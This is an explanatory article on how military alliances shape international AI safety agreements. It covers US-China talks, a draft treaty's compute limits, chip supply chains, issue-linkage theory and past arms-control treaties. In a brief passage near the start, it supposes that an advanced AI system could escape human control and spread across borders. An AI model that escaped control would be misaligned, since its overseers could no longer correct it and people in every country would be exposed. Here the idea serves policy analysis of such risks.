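# Security Alliances and International Agreements on AI Safety

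## What an AI safety agreement would need, and where alliances enter

An AI safety agreement commits states to reducing the dangers of advanced AI, for example through limits, testing or reporting, whether or not it is legally binding. It can range from a hotline for warnings to a ban on training models above a certain size. It usually covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The two states that matter most are the United States and China, whose companies build most of those systems. But some of the machines, chips and buildings behind frontier AI are in other countries, several of which rely on the United States for their defence.

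States might want such agreements because some of the dangers cross borders. Advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and a system that escaped human control in one country would not stay there. A government that restrains only its own developers may fall behind a rival and still face the danger from the rival's AI. Lawmakers in both Washington and Beijing already appear to have backed away from stricter rules for fear of losing ground to each other, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest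 Chinese company caught up. They guess that a joint US-Chinese pause, if nobody enforced it in other countries, would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. These guesses explain why an agreement needs to include third countries as well as the two rivals.

The US government leans towards a different answer, staying ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead may well help against hackers, but it does much less to protect against a system that its own makers cannot control, the danger that worries Scher and colleagues most.

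### From warnings to limits on training

The least demanding agreement only requires states to tell each other when something goes wrong, for example when a model breaks into foreign computers. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings. Each side keeps its models and secrets and decides what to report. This makes a warning channel easy to accept, but a government can stay silent about the incidents that embarrass it most.

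Shared testing is more demanding. In its weak form, states only exchange testing methods, which US and Chinese officials planned to do at a dialogue in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In its strong form, a model's release depends on its test results. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that every future frontier model must undergo set tests of how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results point to an unmanageable risk, the developer must reduce it and confirm the reduction in further tests before releasing the model on a large scale. Someone must choose the tests, decide which scores are unacceptable, and verify that the tested model is the one customers will use. Baker and colleagues also caution that, under any technical rule, even perfect proof that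 a model scored below a threshold would not show that the threshold has anything to do with the danger.

A state can also agree to limit the spread of chips or models. The United States already does this alone. China can buy nothing better than the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia, and needs a US licence even for that. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

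Turning one-sided controls into an agreement requires each side to give something up, and the two sides have different things to offer. American firms design the chips that China wants. Chinese developers publish near-frontier open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run at little cost, and no government can recall them once copies have spread. A limit on spreading models would therefore heavily burden Chinese companies, while a limit on spreading chips would mostly repeat existing US policy.

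Limits on training go furthest. They usually work through compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, because compute comes from expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can find and count. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. Scher and colleagues propose two thresholds:

| Total compute in a training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
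|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft's compute ceiling is low enough that existing models would exceed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can download both. The draft also restricts research into algorithms, because better algorithms make it possible to train a more capable model each year with the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

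Promises about military use are a separate matter because they govern how armies use AI without limiting how capable it can become. Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

### Who holds what a deal would need

Any rule has to restrain the developers, who are concentrated in the United States and China. Using a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, South Korea's science ministry counts 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Private investment is even more lopsided. Brookings cites a Stanford University estimate of nearly $286 billion in American private AI investment in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's funding.

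The supply chain for AI hardware spans several countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs, including Nvidia's. Chatham House, the London policy institute, regards ASML and TSMC as sources of influence for their home governments, and notes that TSMC faces possible conflict between China and Taiwan. South Korea is a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Japan mostly supplies production equipment, wafers and specialised materials. Some of these positions are chokepoints, meaning parts of a supply chain that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot quickly replace.

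Finished chips then go to places with electricity, money and a friendly government. The United Arab Emirates became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build very large data centres. Chatham House describes the country as providing capital, energy and location, and giving up technological independence, in return for access to advanced American models. The European Union opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven AI "gigafactories". Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Customers can rent a data centre's computing power from another continent, so its location does not determine who uses it. For that reason, the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese customers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

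The United States and its allies depend on each other. American chip designers need Dutch machines and Korean memory. Despite Japan's industrial strength, Noetra will run on American processors and so remain within reach of American law.

### Alliances, patrons and allies

An alliance is a formal promise between states to help each other in war, usually in a treaty. NATO members, including the United States and the Netherlands, promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and the United States has separate defence treaties with Japan and South Korea. Taiwan is not an American ally in this sense, because Washington ended its defence treaty with Taipei in 1980 and has since sold the island arms without promising to fight for it. The Emirates' tie to the United States, as Chatham House describes it, consists instead of data centres, investment and access to technology. China's only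 formal defence ally is North Korea, so most of the alliance problems in an AI safety agreement arise on the American side.

Allies are seldom equals. The stronger state, or patron, supplies most of the protection, and in everyday usage "ally" means the weaker one. The weaker state gets a defence that it could not afford alone, and in return it commonly hosts bases, buys the patron's weapons and gives weight to the patron's wishes on other matters. The United States could survive the loss of any one ally, but losing the United States would be much more serious for South Korea or Estonia, and both sides know this when they negotiate over other issues.

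Chatham House warns that a junior partner in AI has little room to manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities shift, may have to adopt its standards, and loses access to the rival bloc's technology. These drawbacks come from technological alignment, so a state can face them without a defence treaty. Technological and military dependence can also work together. Middle powers are states that have real weight in the economy or in AI supply chains but cannot match the United States or China alone. Brookings expects that if they built up their own AI capacity, Washington might use its security relationships to discourage them. Governments such as Japan's and South Korea's have to plan for that possibility.

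So a state's position on AI seldom comes from its view of AI alone, and this is also true between rivals with no alliance. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade talks, at the eighth round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the official summary of Xi's visit to Washington that month, lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh of eight items, after Iran's nuclear commitments, a $30 billion tariff arrangement and cooperation against drugs, and before two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The list does not prove that either side traded one item for another, and the Chinese text does not link them, but the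 subjects share negotiators and a calendar. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the leaders' meetings before Shenzhen had also extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, while the dispute over AI chips continued.

### Four points of entry

Alliances matter when states decide who signs an AI safety agreement, whose assets it covers, who inspects and who punishes a breach. The draft by Scher and colleagues is a useful example because it specifies how the agreement would work.

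The agreement starts with the United States and China, which form an executive council to govern it. The council can admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but it is meant to stay small so that the rules are easy to change. Other states are offered security and access to AI infrastructure if they join, and face economic sanctions if persuasion fails. Japan and the Netherlands would have to accept rules that their main ally wrote with its chief rival. The offer of security is also an odd inducement for states that the United States already protects by treaty. Taiwan is a harder case because the agreement needs its chip factories, but China claims the island as its territory and would resist its signing as a state.

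The agreement would immediately apply to allies' property. It would track new chips from the point of production, relying on the narrowness of the chip supply chain, and this would involve Taiwan and its suppliers. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, older Nvidia processors that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Noetra's planned cluster would have roughly 1,700 times that many processors, and they are newer and faster. This Japanese project to train models for robots would therefore come under an inspection regime run by Washington and Beijing.

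Inspection is the riskiest part of the agreement for an ally. The draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and it protects the right of both the United States and China to do their own checks. Chinese inspectors in a Texas data centre could expose American secrets, but Washington can weigh that risk for itself. In an Osaka data centre, they may expose the secrets of both Japanese firms and American suppliers, and Japan has no seat on the council that sent them. American inspectors could go instead, but Beijing would then depend on its rival to report honestly on that rival's ally. Baker and colleagues describe ways to check compliance that require less trust, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them.

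Punishment also depends on allies. The draft provides for export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of a forbidden project. Controls on chipmaking inputs work only if the Dutch, Japanese, South Koreans and Taiwanese apply them, and Washington's alliances help because it has long experience in persuading its partners to cooperate. But when the offender is an ally, its patron must penalise a state that it has promised to defend. If the patron hesitates and China acts alone, with sabotage or force, the patron must decide whether its defence treaty obliges it to respond.

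As of December 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement limiting frontier AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their September summit closed without a formal AI agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two countries have agreed on an incident channel, but public statements leave out who will staff it and what follows an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. US-led groups such as Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories, coordinate supply chains.

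## Issue linkage: how joining two bargains can make or break a deal

Issue linkage means making a settlement on one issue depend on a settlement of another. The United States and China would have practised it if they had agreed in September 2026 that a tariff cut would lapse when either of them abandoned the AI dialogue. Negotiators usually turn to linkage when a deal on one subject alone would leave somebody worse off, as most proposals to limit AI would.

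### Linkage and its neighbours

Issue linkage resembles several other bargaining moves, including the side payment, in which one party gives another a benefit on a separate matter so that it accepts a deal. When the Obama administration was trying to empty the Guantánamo Bay prison, American diplomats offered the Pacific state of Kiribati incentives worth millions of dollars to take in Chinese Muslim detainees. Only the United States had a problem to solve in that case, whereas in issue linkage each party has something it wants settled and gives ground on what the other wants. The difference can be less clear when money is involved. When American officials asked Yemen's president to start a rehabilitation programme for Yemeni detainees, he asked how many dollars the United States would bring, and the two governments then had to negotiate over money as well as prisoners. Many political scientists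 therefore treat linkage as one kind of side payment.

A threat, unlike an offer, leaves its target worse off than before if the target refuses. American diplomats told Slovenia to take a Guantánamo prisoner if it wanted a meeting with Obama, though the exchange never happened. The demand was a threat if Slovenia could have expected the meeting anyway, and an offer if it could not. Similarly, an American promise to sell China better processors in return for a training limit is an offer compared with today's export controls, but the partial lifting of a penalty compared with the trade that preceded them.

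A package deal trades concessions among the articles of a single treaty. Between 2004 and 2006, European Union governments negotiated a directive to open up trade in services. The more liberal states accepted a different legal principle for it, and the more protectionist ones let the European Commission screen national laws for barriers, as McKibben and Western recount in *Levels of Linkage*. The political scientist Paul Poast distinguishes issue linkage from such a package by whether the states could have negotiated the subjects separately. His example in *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (2013) is the 1946 defence pact between Britain and Jordan, which also promised equal treatment in commerce. States usually sign defence and trade treaties separately, so the commerce clause was a linkage. By this test, a treaty that limited both training runs and research into algorithms would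 be a package deal. A treaty that exchanged a training limit for chip sales would be issue linkage, because Washington already regulates chip exports without any treaty on training.

The modern theory of issue linkage dates from around 1980. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-publicised proposals for linkage came from governments that were strong on one subject and wanted to use that strength on others. They drew another rationale from the economics of exchange, in which two states that care most about different subjects can both gain by trading concessions, and so can reach agreements that neither would sign if the subjects were negotiated separately.

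Haas (1980) argued in *Why Collaborate?* that governments come to see subjects as connected because they regroup issues as their knowledge and goals change. Scholars of the period called a link substantive if it rested on a real connection between the subjects, and tactical if a negotiator had tied them together only for leverage. Covering chips and training runs in one rule would be a substantive link, since both concern compute, whereas tying AI to the drug trade would be tactical and would probably last only as long as the leverage behind it.

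In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) treated the issues and parties in a negotiation as things that negotiators choose. Adding or removing issues or parties can create, widen, shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

### The arithmetic, with and without an ally

An invented example shows all of these effects. State A wants a limit on training runs, and state B wants access to chips. The numbers show how much better or worse off each government thinks it would be.

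| Deal | A | B | Ally C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit alone | +5 | −2 | | +3 |
| Chip access alone | −3 | +6 | | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 | | +6 |
| Both, if C loses 4 | +2 | +4 | −4 | +2 |
| Both, if C loses 7 | +2 | +4 | −7 | −1 |

B rejects the training limit and A rejects chip access, although each measure would do more good than harm overall. If they must take both or neither, A gains a net 2 and B gains a net 4. The trade works without either side changing its view of the measures, because A cares more about training and B cares more about chips. If A lost 6 from chip access instead of 3, it would end up 1 worse off and would refuse the pair unless B offered something else.

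Now suppose the deal also needs the consent of C, an ally of A that makes the machines used in chip factories. C loses 4, perhaps because the chips would strengthen a nearby rival. The surplus is 6, so A and B can make up C's loss and still have 2 to share. But A gains only 2, so at least half of C's compensation has to come from B, the state that C fears. If A were the United States and B were China, China would have to help compensate Japan or the Netherlands for accepting its deal with the United States. It could do this without cash, for example by easing its restrictions on the ally's trade, but the ally would then have to trust China to keep its word.

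If C loses 7, no payment can make the deal work, because it leaves the three states 1 worse off in total. A and B can drop whatever hurts C, add another issue that raises the total by more than 1, or find a way to proceed without C's consent.

The sums above also assume that a payment is worth as much to C as it costs A and B, but it may be worth less. For instance, an ally that only half believes a patron's promise of extra protection may value it at less than it costs the patron. If C valued each unit at two-thirds of its cost, making up a loss of 4 would cost 6 and use up the whole surplus.

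Adding parties can also help. Sebenius gives a business example in which a buyer too cautious to meet a seller's price can do so after bringing in partners to share the risk. Allies might similarly share the cost of inspections. But adding issues can also break a deal. If B insisted on adding a territorial claim on which it would gain 3 and A would lose 4, A would be 2 worse off than with no deal and would walk away from a bargain that both sides had wanted.

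So far each state has acted as a single decision-maker. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) splits one state into a president, who proposes deals, and Congress, which can veto them. The foreign government can also veto them. Policy on each of two subjects lies on a scale from 0 to 1. On both subjects, Congress wants 1, the foreign government wants 0 and the president wants one half. Current policy is three-quarters on the first subject and one quarter on the second. The president cannot move either policy to one half separately, because Congress would block lowering the first and the foreign government would block raising the second. If he proposes both changes together, Congress and the foreign government each end up closer overall to what they want, by Musgrave's measure of distance, so both accept and the president gets his preferred policy on both subjects.

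Musgrave's main case is Richard Nixon. Between 1969 and 1972, his administration obtained limits on Japanese textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Taiwan's textiles threatened the same American industry, and Washington had similar leverage there, but Nixon refused to use it to link the issues. Musgrave concludes that a leader's independence may matter most for resisting linkage. His cases suggest that not every linked deal between a patron and an ally is a trade between equals, because the patron's leader largely decides which issues are linked.

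### Why linked promises hold, and how they break

No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise about training runs, so each must continue to find it worthwhile to comply. Economists model this as a game that the same players repeat indefinitely. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government puts on the next period compared with the present one. A benefit of *v* in every future period is then worth *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *v* × *d*/(1 − *d*). A government that cheats makes a one-time gain but loses all these future benefits, because the other side stops cooperating for good. The promise holds if the gain from cheating is no larger than *v* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

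With *d* at 0.75, the multiplier *d*/(1 − *d*) is 3. The figures below are again invented, and they apply to both governments alike.

| Promise | Gain from cheating once | Value per period | Value of the future | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10 | 2 | 6 | No |
| Chip trade | 3 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| Both, linked | 13 | 6 | 18 | Yes |

When the two promises are linked, a breach of either ends both. The training limit would fail on its own because breaking it is too tempting. The chip trade has more deterrence than it needs, because a government that cheated would lose 12 to gain 3. Once the two governments link the promises, the threat of losing the chip trade also deters them from breaking the training limit.

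*Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) generalizes this argument to two countries and any number of issues. On each issue, both countries would gain from cooperating but are tempted to cheat. If the countries are alike and the issues do not affect each other, a single agreement covering every issue works best, because spare deterrence on one issue can help enforce cooperation on another. In that case, rules that keep issues separate, such as the trade regime's restrictions on using trade sanctions to enforce other agreements, only do harm.

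Spagnolo assumes that both governments have complete information, and he sets aside the bureaucratic costs of large agreements. But inspectors of AI data centres would sometimes be wrong. If there is a one-in-ten chance in each period that they falsely report a breach of the training limit, and the other side responds by ending both promises, the linked deal has only a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period. That lowers the effective weight on the future from 0.75 to 0.675, and the value of the future from 18 to about 12.5, which is less than the 13 that a government could gain by cheating. Each side then has reason to cheat even before a false alarm, and the chip trade, which would have been safe alone, collapses along with the limit. If the chance of a false alarm were one in twenty, the future would be worth about 14.9 and the deal would just hold.

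Impatience can also make a linked deal fail. If a new leader took office with *d* at 0.6, future cooperation under the linked deal would be worth 9, less than the temptation of 13, while future cooperation on the chip trade alone would be worth 6, more than the temptation of 3. Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* extends the point to domestic politics. If governments connect the punishments, a broken bargain at home can bring down cooperation abroad, and vice versa.

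Chips and training limits are also hard to link, because chips make a secret training run more rewarding. If access to chips raised the temptation to break the training limit from 10 to 16, the total temptation would be 19 and the linked deal would fail. Spagnolo calls issues complements when cheating on both at once is especially rewarding. He finds that governments may do better to give each of these issues to a separate, independent agency, as long as this prevents a government from cheating on both at once. Linkage can then do harm if it makes such a division impossible.

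Another drawback of using chips for enforcement is that the buyer keeps those already delivered. After a breach, the seller can withhold only future deliveries. To enforce a training limit this way, a seller would have to deliver the chips in instalments or rent out computing power that it could switch off.

### The evidence from alliances and the European Union

For a long time scholars had case studies of linkage but little direct statistical evidence that it worked. One reason was that the standard collections of alliance data listed only signed treaties, and testing whether an offer helps to close deals also requires data on the offers that failed. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) searched published diplomatic histories for alliance talks that had collapsed and added them to a database of signed alliances. The combined data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that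 involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 ended in agreement and 127 did not.

Poast then used matching to pair each negotiation in which someone offered trade cooperation with a similar one in which nobody did, and compared how often the two groups reached agreement. From 1860 to 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, a figure he also reports in his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. Historians may have left out some offers that failed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. Allowing for such gaps, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points.

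For 1815 to 1859 he found no positive effect. His estimate was a fall of 51 points, although he advises great caution because the sample is so small. He attributes the difference to the value of the trade deals on offer. Before 1860, many Europeans suspected that free trade was a British scheme to ruin their industries. That year Britain and France signed the Cobden–Chevalier treaty, the first major free-trade agreement between European powers, which made such deals respectable.

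These are the best numbers available, but they rest on very few cases. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, and 12 of those concerned trade. In the earlier period, Poast matched negotiations on features such as the size of the smallest army, shared borders, a looming crisis and the kind of alliance under discussion. None of these measures how well the talks were already going. Matching of this kind therefore cannot rule out the argument, made by some sceptics of linkage, that states add issues to a treaty only when they were likely to agree on the main one anyway.

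*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) tests whether states also keep linked promises. Poast looks at buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, so protecting it is dangerous and an ally that promises to do so has good reason to back out. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their partners than other buffer states did. They also avoided invasion and occupation more often, and third parties attacked them less. Poast reasons that if linkage helps in such a hard case, it should help almost anywhere. The comparison doesn't rule out that states wrote trade clauses mainly with buffers they already cared enough to defend.

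Trade and security can also conflict within a working alliance. *Linkage Diplomacy* (Davis 2008) examines the alliance between Britain and Japan from 1902 to 1923. Britain gave Japan favourable economic treatment to strengthen the alliance, but competition between British and Japanese firms made it hard to keep granting benefits without getting any back. In tariff talks, where business had more say, Britain used the alliance as leverage to make Japan reciprocate. Davis concludes that governments prefer to give economic favours that do not hurt the ruling party's main supporters, and that a legislature's involvement pushes them towards using security ties for economic gain. Musgrave disputes this explanation and traces the linkage to the executive's control of the agenda. On either account, an ally that accepts AI limits in return for American trade favours should expect those favours to meet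 resistance from American firms and Congress.

McKibben and Western studied 70 legislative proposals in the European Union. Governments reached consensus on 58 of them, although the rules required it for only 25. The two scholars estimated the room for trade-offs within each proposal from where every government stood on each issue and how much it cared. Moving from the first to the third quantile on this measure made consensus 2.5 times as likely. They also counted the chances for trades between separate proposals, such as other laws that ministers adopted in the same month or discussed at the same meeting. These chances had no clear effect in either direction, but a count of neighbouring laws is a crude measure of real vote-trading and could have missed an effect.

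Their 146 interviews with member states' representatives make it more convincing. Officials said that trades between separate laws were rare and often meant to block something. Germany, for example, helped Britain hold up a directive on temporary workers in return for support on another law. Such trades seldom build agreement for two reasons. Different ministries write the negotiating instructions for different laws, and the ministry that loses out has no reason to go along. The votes also take place separately, so a government that has already received its favour can go back on its promise.

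These findings fit better with Poast's than they first appear to. His successful linkages put trade clauses in the alliance treaty, so each government had to accept or reject the whole text. In McKibben and Western's terms, that is a trade-off within one agreement, even though the subjects could have had separate treaties. The September understandings between Washington and Beijing are separate, and either government can abandon one without giving up the others, which makes them more like the European trades that seldom worked.

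### How far alliance results carry over to AI

Poast argues that success in alliance talks, where a state's survival may be at stake, is a good sign for negotiations of almost every other kind. In *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues 2021), a discussion of Poast's later book, Tongfi Kim is more cautious about generalizing from the period before 1945, because alliances since then have more often joined very unequal partners. Kim also suggests that the end of colonial empires may have changed how trade and alliances are related.

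The later book gives linkage a smaller place. Poast explains success mainly by whether the parties have compatible war plans. When they do not, the outcome depends on whether they have attractive alternatives to a deal. Brett Ashley Leeds, another participant in the discussion, notes that linkage has no explicit role in this theory, although a state with poor alternatives may offer trade or aid to win a partner over. For AI, the equivalent of compatible war plans would be a shared view of the danger and of what to do about it. Washington and Beijing do not have one, and the US government regards staying ahead as a good alternative to a treaty. On this reading, the two are in the position where alliance talks most often failed, and any linked benefit would have to be worth more to Washington than its lead.

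Linking chip sales to a training limit raises a problem that none of the alliance studies had to deal with. Britain did not weaken its alliance with Japan by trading with Japan, but when the United States sells advanced chips to China, it strengthens China in the competition that a training limit is supposed to calm. This drawback grows with the size of the inducement. Tariffs or market access would have less of this drawback, but they would be more tactical in Haas's sense and so easier for the next government to take back. Compliance is also harder to observe. Everyone can see whether an ally has sent its army, while a training run may leave few signs outside the building where it takes place.

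For these reasons, the alliance evidence applies better to bargains between the United States and an ally, such as the Netherlands or Japan accepting a limit in return for trade terms, than to one between the United States and China. For those two rivals, American attempts to tie arms control to Soviet conduct elsewhere are a closer parallel. Even for allies, Poast's 36-point figure is not a forecast, because it comes from at most a dozen offers, made when trade was the main thing one state could offer another.

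The evidence is more useful for designing a deal than for predicting one. Both the alliance and the European findings support writing the exchange into one text, so that nobody can take the benefits of one half and then reject the other. The false-alarm calculation is a reason to choose punishments that leave most of the agreement in place. A disputed inspection could delay the next shipment of chips while everything else continued, though this would deter deliberate cheating less.

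## What allies fear when the great powers negotiate

In the invented bargain between states A and B, A's ally C lost out because B's chips would strengthen a dangerous neighbour. Real allies have more to worry about when their protector negotiates with a rival. They may fear abandonment, in which their partner fails to defend them or bargains away their interests. They may also fear entrapment, in which they are drawn into a conflict or policy that serves their partner and not them. An ally can have both fears at once, and easing one usually makes the other worse.

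### The alliance dilemma

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the problem in a 1984 article, *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. A small state that doubts its protector would fight for it can contribute more to the alliance, for example through bases and arms purchases. This gives the protector more reason to stay, but it also ties the small state to the protector's quarrels, and a protector that is sure of support may pick more of them. If the small state keeps its distance instead, it stays out of those quarrels but gives the protector less reason to help it in a crisis. The protector has a similar problem, since a very firm promise may make its ally reckless.

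Snyder connected this choice to the way each partner treats the opponent.

| The patron's policy towards the rival | Ally's fear of abandonment | Ally's fear of entrapment |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | Falls | Rises |
| Conciliation | Rises | Falls |

By this logic, an agreement with a rival should mainly make allies fear abandonment, because it is conciliatory. But it can also make them fear entrapment if they have to carry out rules they did not write. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, Japan might suspect that the United States had given up some of Japan's protection to get China's consent. Japan might also expect to have to shut down projects of its own or stop trading with a third country that broke the rules.

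Snyder thought the dilemma was worse in a world of several great powers, where partners can change sides, and used Europe between 1904 and 1914 as his example. In the Cold War, neither the United States nor Western Europe had an alternative partner, so NATO's members could quarrel without much risk of breaking up the alliance. Japan and South Korea cannot change sides easily either, but the United States now has more freedom than it had in 1984, and its president has been seeking closer ties with both Beijing and Moscow.

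### The dispute over entrapment

Several scholars doubt that entrapment happens often. Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States* (2011) distinguishes it from entanglement, in which an alliance obliges a state to join a costly and unprofitable enterprise. Entrapment is the form of entanglement in which the partner has taken risks that the alliance's terms did not cover. Kim finds it rare because governments foresee the danger and write narrow obligations into their treaties.

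Michael Beckley, in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), looked for conflicts since 1945 in which alliances had drawn the United States into fighting or confrontation. He found five possible cases (the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo) and considered even those doubtful. He argues that a superpower with many allies can use loopholes, evade dangerous commitments and play one ally's demands off against another's. He adds that Americans who blame allies for failed American wars should look for the causes at home.

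RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* lists the ways critics think alliances draw the United States into conflicts. One is that the United States comes to adopt its partners' interests as its own. If that is right, some wars that look like free American choices began with an ally's view of the threat, and Beckley's count would miss them. Jennifer Lind's review essay *Do Alliances Entangle* (2016) calls his article excellent but criticises its argument and treats the question as open.

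Most of this research is about whether allies drag in the United States. For an AI agreement, it matters at least as much whether the United States drags in its allies, and Beckley's reasons for optimism apply poorly to that question. A state with a single protector cannot play protectors off against each other, and it risks more by evading a commitment. The pressure on allies is also usually to adopt a policy rather than to fight a war. In August 2026 the State Department was drafting a letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI, according to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), which cites a Reuters report on a leaked memo. The letter would warn them that joining China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization would exclude them from the American coalition. Kazakhstan, a possible source of critical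 minerals, already belonged to both camps.

### The Washington naval treaties: a limit that ended an alliance

Britain and Japan became allies in 1902, chiefly against Russia. When they renewed the treaty in 1911, they added a clause meant to keep Britain out of a war with the United States, the kind of precaution that Kim describes. By 1921 the alliance had outlived its original purpose, and Japan's most likely enemy at sea was the United States, which Britain did not want to fight. Despite the clause, Washington disliked the alliance. Canada, which would have suffered most from a quarrel between Britain and the United States, pressed London to drop it, while Australia, nearer to Japan, wanted to keep it.

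The Washington Conference opened in November 1921 with an American proposal to scrap ships and stop building new ones. Five naval powers agreed to limit their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers.

| State | Capital ships allowed, in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

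Japanese naval officers wanted 70 per cent of the American figure. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60. In return, Japan obtained a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong as well as Japan's own outlying islands, but not Hawaii or Singapore. Without stronger bases near Japan, the American fleet would have struggled to use its larger numbers there, which partly made up for Japan's lower ratio.

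A separate treaty among the United States, Britain, Japan and France replaced the alliance. Its members promised to respect each other's Pacific islands and to consult in a dispute, a much weaker commitment to Japan than a promise of military help. Britain had in effect given up an ally to reach terms with a naval rival. Yet Japan took part in the talks and signed both treaties. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, judged that his country could not win a shipbuilding race against the United States, so the ratio protected Japan too.

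France, Britain's partner in the First World War, had less to gain and resisted more. It wanted twice the capital-ship tonnage it received. Prime Minister Aristide Briand accepted the lower figure after a direct American appeal, but refused comparable limits on submarines and smaller warships. The treaty therefore did not limit the total number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and the powers soon began competing to build cruisers.

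The naval powers extended the Washington treaty's limits to smaller ships at London in 1930, on terms that many Japanese officers resented. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi forced the new treaty through, and later that year a nationalist shot him. He died of the wound in 1931. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

It is hard to say how much the loss of the alliance contributed to Japan's leaving the treaties. The Depression, the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and the navy's anger over the ratio would all have strained them anyway. Still, by 1934 Japan had no ally to lose by leaving, and Britain had little to offer it to stay.

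### SALT: whose weapons count?

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union first had to decide which weapons to limit. Moscow wanted to count any nuclear weapon that could hit the other side's territory from where it was based. This would have included the American fighter-bombers that protected Washington's allies from bases in Britain and West Germany, since they could reach the Soviet Union. It would have excluded the Soviet medium-range missiles that threatened those allies, which could destroy Paris or Bonn but could not reach the United States.

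The Americans refused, and the dispute over these "forward-based systems" was one reason the two governments gave up on a full treaty for offensive weapons in 1971. In 1972 they signed a treaty on missile defences and an interim freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers. Moscow also claimed the right to build more missile submarines if NATO allies expanded their own fleets beyond a certain size. Washington rejected this claim. The Soviet side did not drop its demand to count the aircraft until 1974, when Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers for each side.

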